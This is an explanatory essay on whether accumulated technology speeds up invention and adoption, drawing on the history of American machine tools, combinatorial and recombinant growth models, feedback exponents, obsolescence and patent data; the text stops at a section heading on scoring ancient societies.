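# Whether each technology makes the next one easier, and whether AI speeds this up

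## How can one technology make the next one easier to invent or adopt?

New technologies usually contain older ones or depend on them. An aeroplane needs an engine, and an engine needs somebody who can make steel. Economists and historians study this dependence to understand economic growth. They ask whether a society that already has many technologies finds the next one easier to get, and whether progress therefore speeds up as technologies accumulate. In this literature, "technology" includes methods and skills as well as devices.

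Electricity in the home is a simple example. Before a family can run an electric washing machine, somebody has to generate current, lay a cable to the street and wire the house. Many families first paid for all this because they wanted electric light. After that, they could add a washing machine for the price of the machine alone, while a family in a house without wiring had to pay for the wiring too. Household wiring also made new appliances easier to design, because an engineer working on a vacuum cleaner could count on a socket in the customer's wall and did not have to design a power source.

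Invention is the creation of the first working version of a new technology, such as a washing machine with an electric motor. Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or country to start using it. Diffusion is its spread over time among potential users. Intensity of use is how much people in a place use a technology once it has arrived, which can differ greatly between two countries that both have electricity. Researchers call the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country the adoption lag.

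Evidence on one of these is not necessarily evidence on the others, and the available records often determine which one a researcher can study. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Comin, Easterly and Gong compiled the technologies of more than 100 countries in 1000 BC, 0 AD and 1500 AD. For those dates they could establish only whether a people had a technology, such as wheeled vehicles (economists call this the extensive margin). For the present day they had to measure how intensively technologies are used, because presence or absence no longer captures the interesting differences between countries.

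### A weak claim and a strong one

In its weak form, the claim that "technology builds on technology" means that earlier technologies make later ones easier to invent or adopt. In its strong form, it means that they help so much that technology grows by a larger percentage each decade than it did the decade before.

The weak form does not imply the strong one. Suppose a country has 100 technologies and adds 10 in a decade, which is growth of 10 percent. Later it has 200 and adds 12 in a decade. The larger stock has helped it add more, so the weak form is true, but growth has fallen to 6 percent. The strong form would require the country to add more than 20, since 20 would only keep growth at 10 percent. A list of cases in which one invention led to another, however long, therefore cannot establish the strong form, because it shows that earlier technologies help but not how much.

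Historians disagree about whether an early technological lead was enough to bring about the Industrial Revolution. Joel Mokyr, and Nathan Rosenberg writing with L. E. Birdzell, argue that experience with technology can't have been enough by itself, because China led for a long time before Europe industrialised. Mokyr adds that many advances in history didn't start a lasting stream of further ones. Kevin Greene disagrees, at least about the West, and sees one long continuum from the European Iron Age through Greece and Rome to the factories. Comin and colleagues observe that, despite this disagreement, these writers describe many of the same ways in which old technology helped new technology along.

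### Nine ways in which old technology helps

Comin and colleagues collected nine such mechanisms from the historians' work to support their model's assumption that a country with more technology pays less to adopt the next one. Many of the cases are about inventing rather than adopting, so it helps to identify who saves money or effort in each mechanism, and on what task.

The washing machine is an example of complementarity, where having one technology lowers the cost of another or raises its benefit. Medieval farming had a longer chain. The heavy plough was used with a system that left part of the land fallow. Draft animals could graze on the fallow, so their feed cost the farmer little, and their dung fertilised the field. Horse collars and nailed horseshoes were worth having only for farmers who kept draft horses. The saving goes to the user, so complementarity mainly affects adoption,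 although a blacksmith who sees customers waiting also has more reason to invent.

Recombination, which means making a new technology by joining existing ones, makes the inventor's work easier. The aeroplane joined an internal combustion engine, a glider and a propeller. Engine makers had already discovered, for other purposes, that fuel burning in a cylinder can turn a shaft, so the aeroplane's builders did not have to. They still had to combine the parts, which was hard.

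Sometimes one industry borrows a way of solving a problem from another, rather than a finished device. Historians' standard example of such a spillover is clockmaking, which began with medieval town clocks and later supplied the precision machining that factories needed. For a recent example, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, listed 81 innovations that have affected the cost of solar power systems since 1970 and traced each to the industry where it began. Several important innovations in the panels came from semiconductor makers, including Czochralski growth, in which a manufacturer pulls a seed crystal out of molten silicon to grow one large crystal. Solar firms could skip much of the trial and error that the chip industry had already done, though for most of the innovations they still had to adapt tools or processes from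 elsewhere. Such borrowing first makes invention easier and later helps buyers by lowering the price. How much of the fall in solar prices came from borrowed ideas is unsettled, and Kavlak and colleagues say they cannot determine this from their data.

Working machines also give scientists something to explain. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat, and physicists developed thermodynamics partly by studying those engines. The theory let engineers calculate the most work a given amount of heat can yield and reject designs that would have to exceed that limit. This kind of knowledge makes the next design easier to find, which helps inventors but does not directly help users.

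Better laboratory equipment has a similar effect by making scientific discoveries easier. Craftsmen who had learned to grind good lenses could make telescopes and microscopes, which let scientists observe what earlier scientists could only guess at. Inventors may benefit from such discoveries much later, or never.

Printing, cheap paper, postal services and encyclopedias made it easier to find out what other people already knew. An inventor who can look up a result does not have to rediscover it, and a mill owner who can read how a machine works can better judge whether to buy one.

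Economies of scale mostly affect adoption. A mechanical reaper costs a farmer the same whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, so it pays only on a farm above a certain size. When an earlier technology, such as bigger ocean-going ships, lets people produce and trade on a larger scale, more of them reach the size at which a new technology pays.

The electric motor was more useful because there were already many machines it could drive. Inventors of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and build on, earn more from it when it has more uses. In a country full of looms, pumps and lathes, the existing machinery increased the reward for inventing the motor and later improving it, without lowering any costs. It also gave each factory that already had machinery more reason to adopt the motor.

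The last mechanism is learning by doing. Over the decades, power stations came to burn far less coal per kilowatt-hour of electricity as the people who built and ran them made many small adjustments. Cheaper electricity makes new electrical appliances a better buy, so learning by doing clearly helps adoption. Whether it also counts as invention depends on how learning by doing is defined. Comin and colleagues include minor innovations in it, while Kavlak and colleagues mention a narrower sense, improvement through repeating routine tasks, which requires no new ideas.

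Some of these mechanisms overlap. The cases come mostly from the Industrial Revolution and later, where the records are best, and Comin and colleagues concede that some of the mechanisms may have started to operate only then. The cases are also a biased sample, since historians wrote about these pairs of technologies because the first led to the second. Nobody has made a matching list of technologies that looked like promising foundations but led to no later ones. The cases are therefore good evidence of how one technology helps another, but not of how often this happens.

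### Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars

The American machine-tool industry shows several of the mechanisms working together. A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal by cutting or grinding it. A lathe turns the workpiece against a cutter, a milling machine rotates the cutter itself, and a grinding machine wears the metal down with an abrasive wheel. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) reports that American firms used virtually none of these machines in 1820. By 1930 the metalworking industries had about 1,050,000.

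The classic account of this growth is Rosenberg (1963), *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, which describes "technological convergence", where products that seem unrelated to customers can be made with nearly the same machining. Eric Hintz gives examples on the National Museum of American History's blog. A workshop that can forge and mill a revolver's trigger can do the same for a sewing machine's bobbin, and one that stamps bicycle sprockets is close to being able to stamp car gears.

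At first nobody could make a living from such skills alone. Rosenberg notes that until about 1840, American machine builders made whatever local customers wanted, because heavy machinery was expensive to move. Some shops that made textile machinery also built locomotives. Joseph Brown, a mechanic in Providence, tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but found too few buyers and made clocks instead. Railways then cut the cost of freight, so a builder could sell a narrow range of machines to the whole country. This is another example of the scale mechanism, in which an earlier technology enlarges the market enough to support a specialised supplier.

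Firearms makers developed many of the early machines. They needed large numbers of near-identical parts, and the government was both a major producer of guns and a major customer. Thomas Blanchard's lathe for turning gunstocks, which have an irregular shape, was also used without his consent to turn lasts, the forms on which shoemakers build shoes. He won a lawsuit over this as late as 1849. British officials who visited American arms factories in 1853 were struck by the gunstock lathe, apparently still unknown in England, and their government bought a set. A technology can evidently be used in one country for years before another adopts it, even when the other is the leading industrial power.

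The methods spread from gun-making to the manufacture of sewing machines, which were a mass-market product from the 1850s on. The federal armoury at Harper's Ferry was using die forging, in which a hammer forces hot metal into a mould, by 1827, and sewing-machine manufacturers were using it by 1856. Workers often carried methods from one industry to another. Albert Eames had worked in firearms before he became foreman of the foundry at the Wheeler and Wilson Sewing Machine Company, where he introduced a press for making casting moulds. Other industries then adopted the press.

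Thomson used the records of one firm, Brown and Sharpe, to trace its inventions. Joseph Brown and his former apprentice Lucian Sharpe won a contract in the late 1850s to make sewing machines in quantity, and Brown's main inventions came out of problems on the shop floor. During the Civil War, Frederick Howe, the superintendent of a nearby rifle factory, asked Brown for turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools in a revolving head so that the operator doesn't have to stop to change them. Brown built them, made the turret revolve automatically, and used the same lathes to make his sewing machines. Howe also pointed out that workers still made twist drills by hand, so Brown invented the universal milling machine, one of the most versatile machine tools of its time. In the 1870s Henry Leland, the head of the sewing-machine department, persuaded Brown that a precision grinding machine would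 sell widely. In each case the firm both used the machine and sold it, so other metalworking businesses could soon buy the solution to a sewing-machine problem.

Bicycle makers were among those who benefited. Albert Pope produced his first "Columbia" bicycles in 1878 in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's plant in Hartford, and a sewing-machine company in Coventry, England, had played the same role a decade earlier. Bicycles needed ball bearings, which work only if all the balls are perfect spheres of the same size, in hardened steel. Only grinding could achieve that, so the bicycle boom led to better grinding. The boom also improved lathes, and here the newer product helped an older one, because locomotive builders adopted new turret lathes designed for bicycle wheel hubs and used them to make crankpins.

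When demand for bicycles fell, many of the makers turned to cars. According to the 1905 census, many factories that had made only bicycles in 1900 were now making mainly cars. Charles Norton, who had developed Brown and Sharpe's line of grinding machines, left the company and built heavier ones for the car industry. His crankshaft grinder reportedly did in 15 minutes what had taken skilled workers five hours by hand. Leland became president of Cadillac. By then the car industry was the toolmakers' largest customer, taking a quarter or more of their output, and machine-tool designers in turn borrowed mechanisms from cars.

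This saved both inventors and buyers money. Inventors could turn a design into a working product without first inventing a way to make its parts. The clearest example in Rosenberg is the typewriter, whose problems remained unsolved until the machinists of the gunmaker Remington took it on. Machine tools affected adoption by lowering prices for buyers. Sewing-machine plants made it possible to produce bicycles in large numbers, although the idea of the bicycle did not come from the sewing machine.

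The knowledge spread largely because workers changed firms. Thomson identified 106 prominent people who had worked at Brown and Sharpe. Almost 70 percent of them left, going to 91 firms that included makers of machine tools, shoe machinery, firearms and cars. Brown and Sharpe complained about this at the time. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) follows Rosenberg in describing the result as a pool of knowledge in a competitive supplying industry that all its customers could draw on. The paper applies the idea to computing and communications.

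Thomson's figures on patents for metalworking lathes help test whether machine tools improved mainly because more industries wanted them, rather than because of skill handed down from gunmaking. Between 1900 and 1921, Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut had 29 percent of the country's machinery workers and 22 percent of its machinists, but 59 percent of its machine-tool workers and 44 percent of the lathe patents. If demand alone had driven invention, patents should have followed the users of the tools, but they were much more concentrated in the states where the tools were made. Thomson takes this as a sign that people learned from producing and using tools, but grants that a correlation doesn't prove it. Brown and Sharpe was also hardly typical. It made less than 3 percent of American machine tools in 1900, and most of the 106 names come from a list of successful former employees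 that the company drew up for its own history.

### How a device becomes a part

By 1900 a car builder could order a grinding machine from a catalogue without thinking about how it worked. The physicist Thomas Fink and several co-authors have tried to quantify this advantage. *How much can we influence the rate of innovation?* (Fink and Reeves, 2019) treats every product as a set of components and calculates how many products a person can make with only some of them. A component may be an object, a skill or a routine, and it never runs out.

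Suppose there are *N* possible components, you hold *n* of them at random, and a product needs *c* different ones. The chance that you hold all *c* is

$$\binom{n}{c} \Big/ \binom{N}{c} \approx \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{c}$$

where the approximation is good if *n* and *N* are much larger than *c*. The number of components sits in the exponent, so it matters enormously. A child who knows half the alphabet has an 11 percent chance of being able to write "banana", which needs three different letters. For "orange", which needs six, the chance is 0.7 percent.

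A technology can become easier to invent when some of its components have already been combined into one. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) uses satellite navigation (GPS) as an example. Broken down far enough, GPS consists of at least 13 components, including lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers. But engineers had already combined some of these into atomic clocks, and once a clock works reliably, it gets a name and can be used as a single component. The designer of GPS then needs only three components, which are atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. By the formula above, somebody with half of a very large set of components would have about one chance in 8,000 of holding all 13 and about one chance in eight of holding all three. GPS has since become a component of other technologies, such as guided missiles and earthquake monitors.

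Each new component also makes the search harder, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Fink and Teimouri compare children who draw the same number of pieces from boxes of Lego. A child who has glued wheels to axles will finish more toys than one who has only loose bricks. A child who has glued together any pieces that ever appear together in a toy will finish the fewest, because she keeps lacking the single brick she needs.

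Fink and Teimouri tested whether turning a combination of components into a single component would raise the number of things a person could make from a random draw. They used 38,970 English words, with letters as components, 56,498 recipes with 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug combinations built from 901 drugs. Most combinations of up to five components did not raise the number. Those that did were 4,426 out of 128,413 for words, 9,839 out of some 65 million for recipes, and 1,381 out of 3,130 for drugs. At least 96 percent of the helpful combinations in each field were complete products, such as whole words, rather than fragments. When Fink and Teimouri turned the best pair into a single component and repeated the step 20 times, the number of makeable products rose by a factor of between two and 28.

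The finding about complete products follows partly from how the model counts components, so it is weaker support than it seems for the view that inventors build from finished technologies. In the model's small example, with the letters a, b, c and d, turning "ad" into a component means that "ad", "add" and "dad" each need one component instead of two. A combination that is already a word therefore helps to make at least that word, while one that isn't a word helps only if other words contain it. The model also ignores prices, so an atomic clock and a screw each count as one component. Even with these limitations, needing fewer components makes a product far more likely to be within reach, provided the new component is one that many products need. Which components those are can change as the collection grows. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*,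 found that one component can start out less useful than another and later overtake it.

### Why some inventions raise growth for longer than others

A few technologies are used as components almost everywhere. Economists call them "general-purpose technologies", a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave its standard meaning in the 1990s. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual three conditions: people adopt the technology widely, it leads to abundant further innovation in products, processes and the organisation of business, and the core technology keeps improving. The paper's examples range from the domestication of plants to the internet.

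In his 1957 study of hybrid corn, Zvi Griliches called it the invention of a method of inventing. Hybrid corn was more a way of breeding than a single product. Seed producers had to apply the method separately to breed a variety suited to each region, and farmers could not adopt hybrid corn until there was a variety for their region. Economists now use "invention of a method of invention" for any tool or technique that makes research more productive.

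Baily and colleagues, who want to know where generative AI belongs, explain the economic difference with a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope. The light bulb let people see better at work and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed it. Say that it raised output per hour by 2 percent in total and that its diffusion took 20 years. Growth was then about 0.1 percentage points a year higher for those 20 years. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed 2 percent higher for good, and growth went back to what it had been before. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

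The dynamo turns mechanical energy into electricity, which wires carry to a motor elsewhere. Before electric motors, factories drove their machines from a central engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the belts saved energy, but that saving alone would have raised growth only once and temporarily, as a light bulb does. Machines with their own motors also no longer had to stand within reach of the belts, so owners slowly rearranged whole factories. Each follow-on innovation like this raises growth temporarily, and these rises overlap. Dynamos and motors also kept getting better and cheaper, which kept raising the level of output that full adoption would eventually bring. Growth can therefore stay higher for a long time even though no single effect is permanent.

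A compound microscope makes discoveries less expensive, so a given research budget produces more of them every year. Baily and colleagues therefore credit inventions like this with a sustained increase in productivity growth, even though a microscope adds little to a workshop's output per hour.

The three examples make the categories look more distinct than they are. Demand for electric light led companies to build central power stations, as Baily and colleagues point out, so even the light bulb had large effects on later technologies. And the microscope's effect is permanent only if discoveries do not become harder to make as scientists use up the easy ones. If they do become harder, cheaper research still brings a gain, which may last a very long time, but growth eventually falls back, as it did with the bulb.

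## When does a growing stock of technology speed up progress, and when does it not?

A better research tool raises growth for good only if the technology a society already has helps enough in finding more. Economists measure this help with a simple law. If *A* is the stock of technology and *c* is a constant, then

$$\text{new technology per period} = c \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

The feedback exponent γ (gamma) measures how strongly the stock raises the rate of new additions. Doubling *A* multiplies the additions by 2 to the power γ. In the earlier example, the country's additions rose from 10 to 12 per decade once its stock had doubled. Its exponent is about 0.26, because 2 to the power 0.26 is about 1.2.

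If γ is 0, the stock doesn't help, and every period brings the same number of new technologies. If γ is between 0 and 1, the additions get larger but don't keep up with the stock, so percentage growth falls. If γ is 1, the additions stay in proportion to the stock, and percentage growth is constant. If γ is above 1, the additions outpace the stock, and percentage growth rises. The weak claim that technology builds on technology is therefore true if γ is above 0, but the strong claim is true only if γ is above 1.

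Comin and colleagues apply a version of this law to countries, using ancient technology to estimate γ. They let the constant differ between countries, to cover everything else that encourages people to take up new technology, and add a term for chance and measurement error. If the countries are otherwise alike, γ also determines what happens to an early lead. Less advanced countries grow faster and the lead eventually disappears if γ is below 1, while the leaders pull further ahead if it is above 1. Comin and colleagues remark that a value above 1 can't be a complete account, because growth would soon become absurdly fast.

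### Three futures with a similar past

Suppose a society has a stock of 100 and is adding 2 per period, so that it starts with 2 percent growth. Suppose also that technology arrives continuously rather than in yearly batches. To give three different exponents this same start, *c* has to be 0.2 for γ = 0.5, 0.02 for γ = 1 and 0.002 for γ = 1.5. The stock after *t* periods is then

$$(10 + 0.1t)^2, \qquad 100\,e^{0.02t}, \qquad \frac{1}{(0.1 - 0.001t)^2}$$

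respectively, which gives these values:

| Periods | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 121 | 122 | 123 |
| 50 | 225 | 272 | 400 |
| 90 | 361 | 605 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 400 | 739 | infinite |

The stock can become infinite by a definite date if each doubling takes sufficiently less time than the last. With γ = 1.5, the first doubling takes 29 periods, the second 21 and the third 15, and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 100 periods, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than 1. With γ = 1, every doubling takes 35 periods, and with γ = 0.5, the first takes 41 and the second 59.

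Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. No real stock of technology can be infinite, so the law must stop holding before then. If growth starts at a rate *g*, the date comes after 1/((γ − 1)*g*) periods. At 2 percent initial growth, that is 50 periods for γ = 2 but 500 periods for γ = 1.1. With an exponent slightly above 1, growth could therefore look steady for centuries.

After ten periods, the three stocks in the table differ by about 2 percent. Counts of a society's technologies usually have larger errors than that, so an observer couldn't tell which of the three futures to expect. A longer record helps only if *c* stayed the same throughout. Wars, laws and the number of people doing research all change *c*, and a rise in *c* can look just like strong feedback.

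### Adding the people who do the research

Economists therefore often take research effort out of the constant and give it its own place in the law:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta \cdot S^{\lambda} \cdot A^{\phi}$$

- *dA/dt* is the amount of new technology per unit of time, and *A* is again the existing stock.
- *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. AI systems that do research would count as additional *S*.
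- λ (lambda) says how much faster technology arrives when more people work on it at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is below 1, they produce less than that, for example because some teams duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) is the feedback exponent for a fixed amount of research effort. It can be negative, if the loss of easy discoveries outweighs the help that researchers get from older technology.
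- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponents γ and φ can differ a lot, because γ also includes any tendency of research effort to grow along with technology. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 1. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows, as in the first column of the table. But technology makes a society richer, and a richer society can pay more researchers. If *S* grows in proportion to *A*, new technology is proportional to *A* to the power 1.5, and growth is explosive, as in the explosive column.

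The law also explains how growth can be steady for a long time even when φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ·*S*^λ·*A*^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, a rising *A* lowers this rate, and only a rising *S* can offset that. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, technology's growth rate settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ). With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and 1 percent more researchers every year, that is 2 percent a year. Technology could also grow 2 percent a year in a society with φ = 1 and a constant number of researchers. Comin and colleagues point out that in the models of Charles Jones, Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom, population growth is what ultimately keeps technology improving. Economists therefore need data on research effort as well as on technology to estimate φ.

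They also have to decide what to count as technology, and the exponent depends on that choice. In the first column of the table, γ is 0.5. Somebody who measured the same society's technology by the square root of *A* would record 10, then 10.1, then 10.2. That is the same addition every period, so this person would report an exponent of zero. (In general, replacing *A* by its *k*-th power changes the exponent from γ to 1 + (γ − 1)/*k*.)

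Changing the measure in this way never moves the exponent from one side of 1 to the other, but some other changes affect it more. Suppose that every invention raises output per worker by 1 percent and that inventors make two a year. The number of inventions then rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth falls and the exponent is zero. Output per worker grows by about 2 percent every year, so the exponent is 1. Both descriptions are correct, so an exponent estimated from a count of patents can't simply be applied to productivity.

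### Why combinations can grow explosively

The best-known reason to expect an exponent γ above 1 is recombination. A stock of *n* items can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 items form 45 pairs and 20 items form 190. If a fixed share of all pairs leads to something new in each period, additions grow roughly with the square of the stock, and γ is about 2.

It may be more realistic to assume that people try each pair of ideas only once. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an explainer on models of innovation, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. Most pairs are useless ("chicken ice cream"), but if 1 percent are viable, they produce 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 untried pairs, which produce 61 more. The number of ideas grows roughly exponentially for about five rounds, then faster still. This is because each new idea can pair with every older one,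 so at a 1 percent success rate it leads to about one more idea when there are 100 others and about ten when there are 1,000.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors went further and allowed combinations of any size. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from their equation:

$$\text{new items in one period} = \alpha_1 M + \alpha_2 \binom{M}{2} + \alpha_3 \binom{M}{3} + \dots + \alpha_M \binom{M}{M}$$

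Here *M* is the number of different items, such as tools, at the start of the period. The terms in tall brackets are the numbers of possible combinations of each size, such as pairs or trios. Each α (alpha) is the share of combinations of that size that produce a new item within one period, and it is smaller for larger combinations because more items are harder to combine. The sum runs from single items, which somebody might modify without adding anything else, to the combination of all *M* items. The equation has no term for losing items, so old items never disappear.

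Steel and colleagues modeled this as a random process in which each group of items has a small chance of producing something new in any short interval. They proved that if nothing disappears, the number of items becomes infinite in a finite time. The more items there are, the sooner the next one arrives, and with combinations of two or more, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.

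In Steel and colleagues' worked case, a society starts with 10 items. In each period, a single item has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one, a pair has 1 in 10,000, a trio has 1 in a million, and so on. The explosion comes after 242 periods on average, with a standard deviation of 12. By the same formula, the society takes about 195 periods to reach 100 items, and the explosion follows in the remaining 47. The result doesn't depend on very large combinations. In simulations where at most four items could combine, the number of items still reached 5,000 after about 250 periods.

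Steel and colleagues see the same long, flat stretch and sudden rise in human history. Our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, Cro-Magnon people had several hundred kinds of tool, and there are billions of different goods today. World output per person has a similar shape over the past 2,000 years. But this is weak evidence for the model, because they compared only the shapes and didn't fit the equation to the data. They also grant that outside changes, such as mass production, international transport and computing, could explain the curve by raising the rate of invention over a century or two.

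Making successful combinations rarer delays explosive growth but doesn't prevent it. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) start with two items and let every combination of two or more succeed, so the number of items goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. If only 1 combination in 100 succeeds, the explosion comes after 85 steps, and if 1 in 10,000 succeeds, it comes after 7,800.

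They also tried a version in which modifying single items adds 1 percent per step and combinations succeed only once in a million tries. The stock grows by almost exactly 1 percent per step for about 210 steps and then explodes, with no sign of this in the earlier curve. A long record of steady growth therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. The change is so abrupt partly because a group of ten items is as easy to combine as a pair in this version, and it happens when there are only about 17 items. If only pairs could combine, combinations wouldn't contribute as much as single modifications until there were about 20,000 items.

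### Obsolescence

These models may explode because they keep every old technology in use. In reality some disappear, as harness shops did after the car arrived, but Steel and colleagues proved that if each item has the same chance of disappearing in every period, the stock still either explodes or dies out. When they repeated their simulation with a 1 percent chance of loss, the stock exploded in seven runs out of ten and died out in the other three. A balance between gains and losses isn't stable, because once the stock is a little above the balance point, gains rise faster than losses.

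Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) came to a different result in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* by modelling inventions as aging with every later invention rather than with every year.

First they let an invention's usefulness fall as a power *a* of its age, so even very old inventions have some chance of contributing. If each new invention combines *k* earlier ones and *a* is below 1, the feedback exponent is *k*(1 − *a*). For pairs, the exponent is 2 without ageing, as before. At *a* = 0.3 it is 1.4, and the number of inventions still explodes. At *a* = 0.5 it is exactly 1, and with faster ageing growth slows down.

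Then they let usefulness fall by a fixed percentage with each later invention, so that inventors soon forget old inventions almost completely. At first, the curve seems to be heading for explosive growth. Later, the number of usable inventions levels off because each new one replaces an older one. In one numerical example, it levels off at the equivalent of about 500,000 fully up-to-date patents. From then on, the number of new inventions per year stays constant, and percentage growth falls towards zero.

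The two papers disagree because they assume different causes of obsolescence. If technologies disappear at a fixed rate per year, a fast enough burst of invention outruns the losses. If new inventions make old ones obsolete, faster invention also means faster obsolescence. Growth can then still explode if old inventions stay useful enough, but not if inventors soon forget them almost completely. Some real technologies are soon replaced by newer ones, as phone chips are within a few years, while others, such as screws, stay in use. Judging which assumption is closer to the truth overall would require data on how long components remain useful. Solé and colleagues set out to understand the possible cases rather than to fit such data.

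### The cost of testing ideas

In all of these models, people can try any number of combinations without any work. In reality, testing them takes work. Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials before he found one that worked as a light bulb filament. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model around this work. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares invention to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones, and argues that the ultimate limit to growth is our ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

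Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in a few equations. Suppose that *H* new combinations become possible in a period and that society spends an amount *R* on developing them, so each gets *R*/*H*. Let π(*R*/*H*) be the chance that a combination with this budget turns into something useful. It is zero if nobody spends anything, and it rises with spending, though each extra dollar helps no more than the last. The number of useful new ideas is then

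$$H \cdot \pi\!\left(\frac{R}{H}\right)$$

At first, there are few enough combinations that society can afford to develop each one properly. The number of combinations, *H*, then limits progress, and growth can accelerate. As *H* grows very large, each combination's share of the total research budget *R* shrinks towards zero. When that share, *R*/*H*, is very small, the chance of success is nearly proportional to it, or about *pR*/*H* for some constant *p*. The expected number of successes across all *H* combinations is then about *pR*, which depends on the research budget but no longer on the number of combinations.

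If society spends a constant share of its output on research, and output grows in proportion to technology, then *pR* is proportional to *A* and technology grows at a steady percentage rate. The feedback exponent γ is then exactly 1. In the law with research effort, φ is zero and λ is 1, so all the feedback comes from a richer society paying for more research.

The example with 100 ideas shows how suddenly the limit can arrive. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* supposes that testing a pair of ideas costs $1 million. At that price, the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for about 21 million tests. In period 5 of the example there are 1.6 million new pairs to test, which would take less than a tenth of that output. In period 6 there are 153 million, which would take about seven times that output.

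The steady growth depends on the cost of a useful idea eventually becoming constant, which may not happen. According to the explainer, Weitzman also considered cases where growth can stop because ideas get harder to combine and progress depends heavily on them, or where there can be a singularity because ideas get easier to combine. He assumed that society always spends the same share of its output on research. Tsur and Zemel instead let society choose the best share at each moment, and found that it becomes constant in the long run only in economies that keep growing. An economy eventually stops doing research and stagnates if investment brings too low a return or if it starts with too little capital.

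Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives another explanation for why growth is steady even though the number of combinations explodes. He treats each combination of ingredients as a recipe, so *N* ingredients give 2 to the power *N* recipes of varying quality. A new recipe helps only if it beats the best one so far, which quickly gets harder as the best one improves. If the quality of recipes follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, someone whose best recipe scores 0 must try two new ones on average to find a better one. At a score of 1 it takes about six tries, and at 5 it takes more than 3 million.

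The two effects can cancel out. As the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage, the number of recipes explodes, but the quality of the best recipe, and therefore productivity, grows only by a steady percentage. According to the explainer, though, people in Jones's model sort through all the recipes for free and pay only to develop the promising ones. If they had to pay to examine each recipe, as in Weitzman's model, progress would slow down.

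### What patents reveal about recombination

Patent records give some idea of how much real invention is recombination. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make the invention new. There are about 161,000 codes, some as specific as the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. When the patent office introduces a new code, it reclassifies older patents, so the codes are consistent over the whole period.

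Of all the patents, 77 percent had at least two codes. Nearly half of those from the 19th century had only one, compared with about 12 percent at the end of the period. About 60 percent of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and that share hardly changed in almost 200 years. But new codes became much rarer relative to patents after about 1870. Inventors have evidently kept making new combinations with few new building blocks.

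The number of possible combinations was always far larger than the number that inventors had used, and the gap widened over time. This fits Weitzman's view that possible ideas aren't scarce, but it isn't strong support, because most of the unused combinations would surely be worthless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues mention. They also found that inventors don't search at random. A random search would almost never hit on the same combination twice, but inventors return to some combinations repeatedly. Many combinations also stay within one field. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, generally regarded as a breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in a single class. Kauffman's equation, in which any group of a given size has the same chance of success, therefore poorly describes how inventors choose what to combine.

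The patent data provide much less evidence about acceleration. The number of new combinations per patent stayed at about 0.6 while the stock of combinations grew enormously, so a larger stock didn't make the average patent any more likely to contain a new one. The number of patents per year rose steeply, but so did the number of people who could apply for them, and Youn and colleagues had no measure of research effort to separate the two. The codes also cover only what is new about an invention, not its other components, and their number depends partly on how finely the patent office divides up technology.

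Solé and colleagues estimated feedback exponents from American patent counts and got a different one for each period. The exponent was about 1 during the industrial revolution and about 0.5 from then until the 1990s. For the most recent period, which ends in 2010, they give 1.5 in one place and about 2 in another. They also fitted an explosive curve to the patents since 1980 and got a singularity, where the number of patents becomes infinite, in 2027. A patent office with a limited number of examiners can't grant infinitely many patents. Solé and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of years and that changes in patent office policy caused some of the sharp movements in the data.

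Patents also record only successes, so they can't show on their own whether useful combinations are getting rarer. In Weitzman's model, whether the economy grows steadily or stagnates depends on this. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many combinations inventors tried and abandoned, and how much each attempt cost.

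## Did societies that adopted technologies early also adopt later ones sooner?

If having more technology makes it easier for a country to adopt the next one, countries that were ahead in the distant past should have stayed ahead for a long time. To test this, Comin and colleagues turned their records for 1000 BC, 0 AD and 1500 AD into a score for each country at each date, then compared the scores with each other and with income and technology use around the year 2000. The scores reflect the technologies a country had adopted, including those invented elsewhere. Western Europe scores slightly higher than China in 1500 AD, partly because Europeans had by then adopted Chinese inventions such as gunpowder.

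### How to score a society

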